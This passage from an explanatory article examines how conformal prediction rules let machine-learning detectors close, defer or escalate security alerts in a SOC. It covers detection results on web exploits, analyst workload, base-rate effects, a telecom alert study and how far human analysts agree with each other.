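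Jev and Clef did much better, but these attack families have been public for years and may have been in their training data. Jev also caught all nine exploits published after its release, although nine is a small number and they were of familiar types. The conformal rule with Jev closed 5% of 423 exploits from 2025 and 2026, including 23% of those that bypass a login. With Clef, it closed 7% overall and 47% of the login bypasses. A forged password reset can look exactly like a real one, so the request alone may not contain enough evidence.

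Kisielewicz and colleagues also estimate daily results for a website that receives ten million requests a day, 10,000 of them attacks from the new path traversal family. With ModernBERT, the system would close 6,509 attacks and defer 99,261 requests. With Jev, it would close 248 attacks and defer 60,507 requests, but would also raise 30,969 false alarms. No human team could review 60,000 requests a day, so another model would have to review them first.

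### What the deferred alerts look like

In the simulated SOC, almost half of the deferred alerts were threats. A SOC shouldn't expect the same, because the share depends on the base rate. If $p$ is the share of threats among all alerts, and the system defers a share $d_T$ of threats and $d_B$ of benign alerts, the share of threats among deferred alerts is

$$\frac{p\,d_T}{p\,d_T+(1-p)\,d_B}.$$

Suppose the system defers 26% of threats and 5% of benign alerts. If half of all alerts are threats, 84% of the deferred alerts are threats, but if only 0.1% of all alerts are threats, that share falls to about 0.5%. The web example is between these two cases, with attacks making up at most 16% of the requests deferred with Jev.

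The workload also depends on where the SOC applies the rule. Deferring 26% of 20,000 alerts would leave analysts with 5,200 a day, or nearly 870 hours of work at ten minutes each. If filters had already reduced the alerts to 300, the system would defer 78, which would take 13 hours. Threats may make up a larger share of alerts after filtering, which would make the simulation's 49% more realistic.

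Ghifiardi and Rachman (2026), in *Constraint-Aware Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning and Unsupervised Anomaly Detection*, studied 74,909 real alerts from an Indonesian telecommunications company, whose analysts had judged 50.3% of them to be threats. The researchers ranked the alerts with three models and capped the share of benign alerts among those sent to analysts, at 10% in the strictest case. Their method doesn't use conformal prediction, and it puts no limit on missed threats.

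Their results for an isolation forest, a model that ranks alerts by how unusual they are, show the effect of that choice. Only 4.1% of its top 10,487 alerts were benign, but these alerts included about a quarter of all threats. More than 27,000 threats would not have reached an analyst. A system can therefore meet a limit that protects analysts' time and still miss most threats, much as a system that does nothing can meet a limit on automatic errors.

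There are also reasons to be cautious about the figures. The paper reports that 99.9% of the top 1,000 alerts were threats. But when the researchers gave analysts 826 alerts from the groups that the same model ranked highest, only 37.7% were threats, which is hard to reconcile with the first figure. One input, the category assigned by the company's alert software, also almost reproduced the analysts' verdicts. It would rank a random threat above a random benign alert 99.5% of the time. Ghifiardi and Rachman checked that the category comes from a fixed rule, but acknowledge that past verdicts may have influenced the rule. The analysts may also have followed the category when they judged the alerts. A limit calibrated on such verdicts would mostly measure how often the system agrees with the older software.

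### People's errors on deferred alerts

Ghifiardi and Rachman also gave three analysts the same 2,000 alerts, chosen from those that two of the models had not ranked near the top. About half were threats according to the earlier verdicts. The analysts did not see the scores.

| | Analyst 1 | Analyst 2 | Analyst 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts escalated | 62.2% | 17.2% | 24.2% |
| Threats caught | 99.9% | 4.8% | 25.1% |
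| Escalated alerts that were threats | 79.7% | 13.9% | 51.3% |

The three analysts agreed with each other no more than chance would predict. Three people are too few to estimate how well analysts do in general, and an earlier analyst's verdict may be wrong. But these analysts judged the alerts left over after the models had made their selection, so their results are the closest available evidence on how people judge a deferred queue. Which analyst is on duty could matter far more than whether the system's limit is 1% or 2%.

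A limit on automatic closures therefore doesn't limit the threats that the whole process misses. Suppose the system closes 1% of threats, defers 26% and escalates 73%. In Microsoft's phishing trial, unaided analysts missed about 21% of threats, and analysts who saw a correct malicious verdict dismissed 12%. If those rates applied here, the process would miss

$$0.01+0.26\times 0.21+0.73\times 0.12\approx 0.15,$$

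or 15% of threats, of which the stated limit covers only one percentage point. The real figure could be higher, since deferred alerts are harder than a random mix. It could also be lower if threats are common enough among them to keep analysts alert, as the face-matching and baggage experiments suggest.

A conformal rule also defers alerts that are hard for the detector even if a person would do no better, as may happen with a forged login request. *Adaptive alert prioritisation in security operations centres via learning to defer* (2025) describes an alternative in which a second model decides whether to rely on the AI's answer or pass the alert to an analyst, based on an estimate of which is more likely to be right. This model could learn to pass on alerts that depend on knowledge of the organisation and leave to the AI those where analysts would only be guessing. To learn this, it needs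 reliable records of whether analysts were right about similar alerts, which SOCs seldom have.

The second model can be wrong too. *Learning to Defer with an Uncertain Rejector via Conformal Prediction* applies conformal prediction to this model, so it can return a set containing both "decide" and "defer" when its prediction is uncertain. The SOC still needs a rule for handling those alerts, and sending them all to an analyst would add to her queue.
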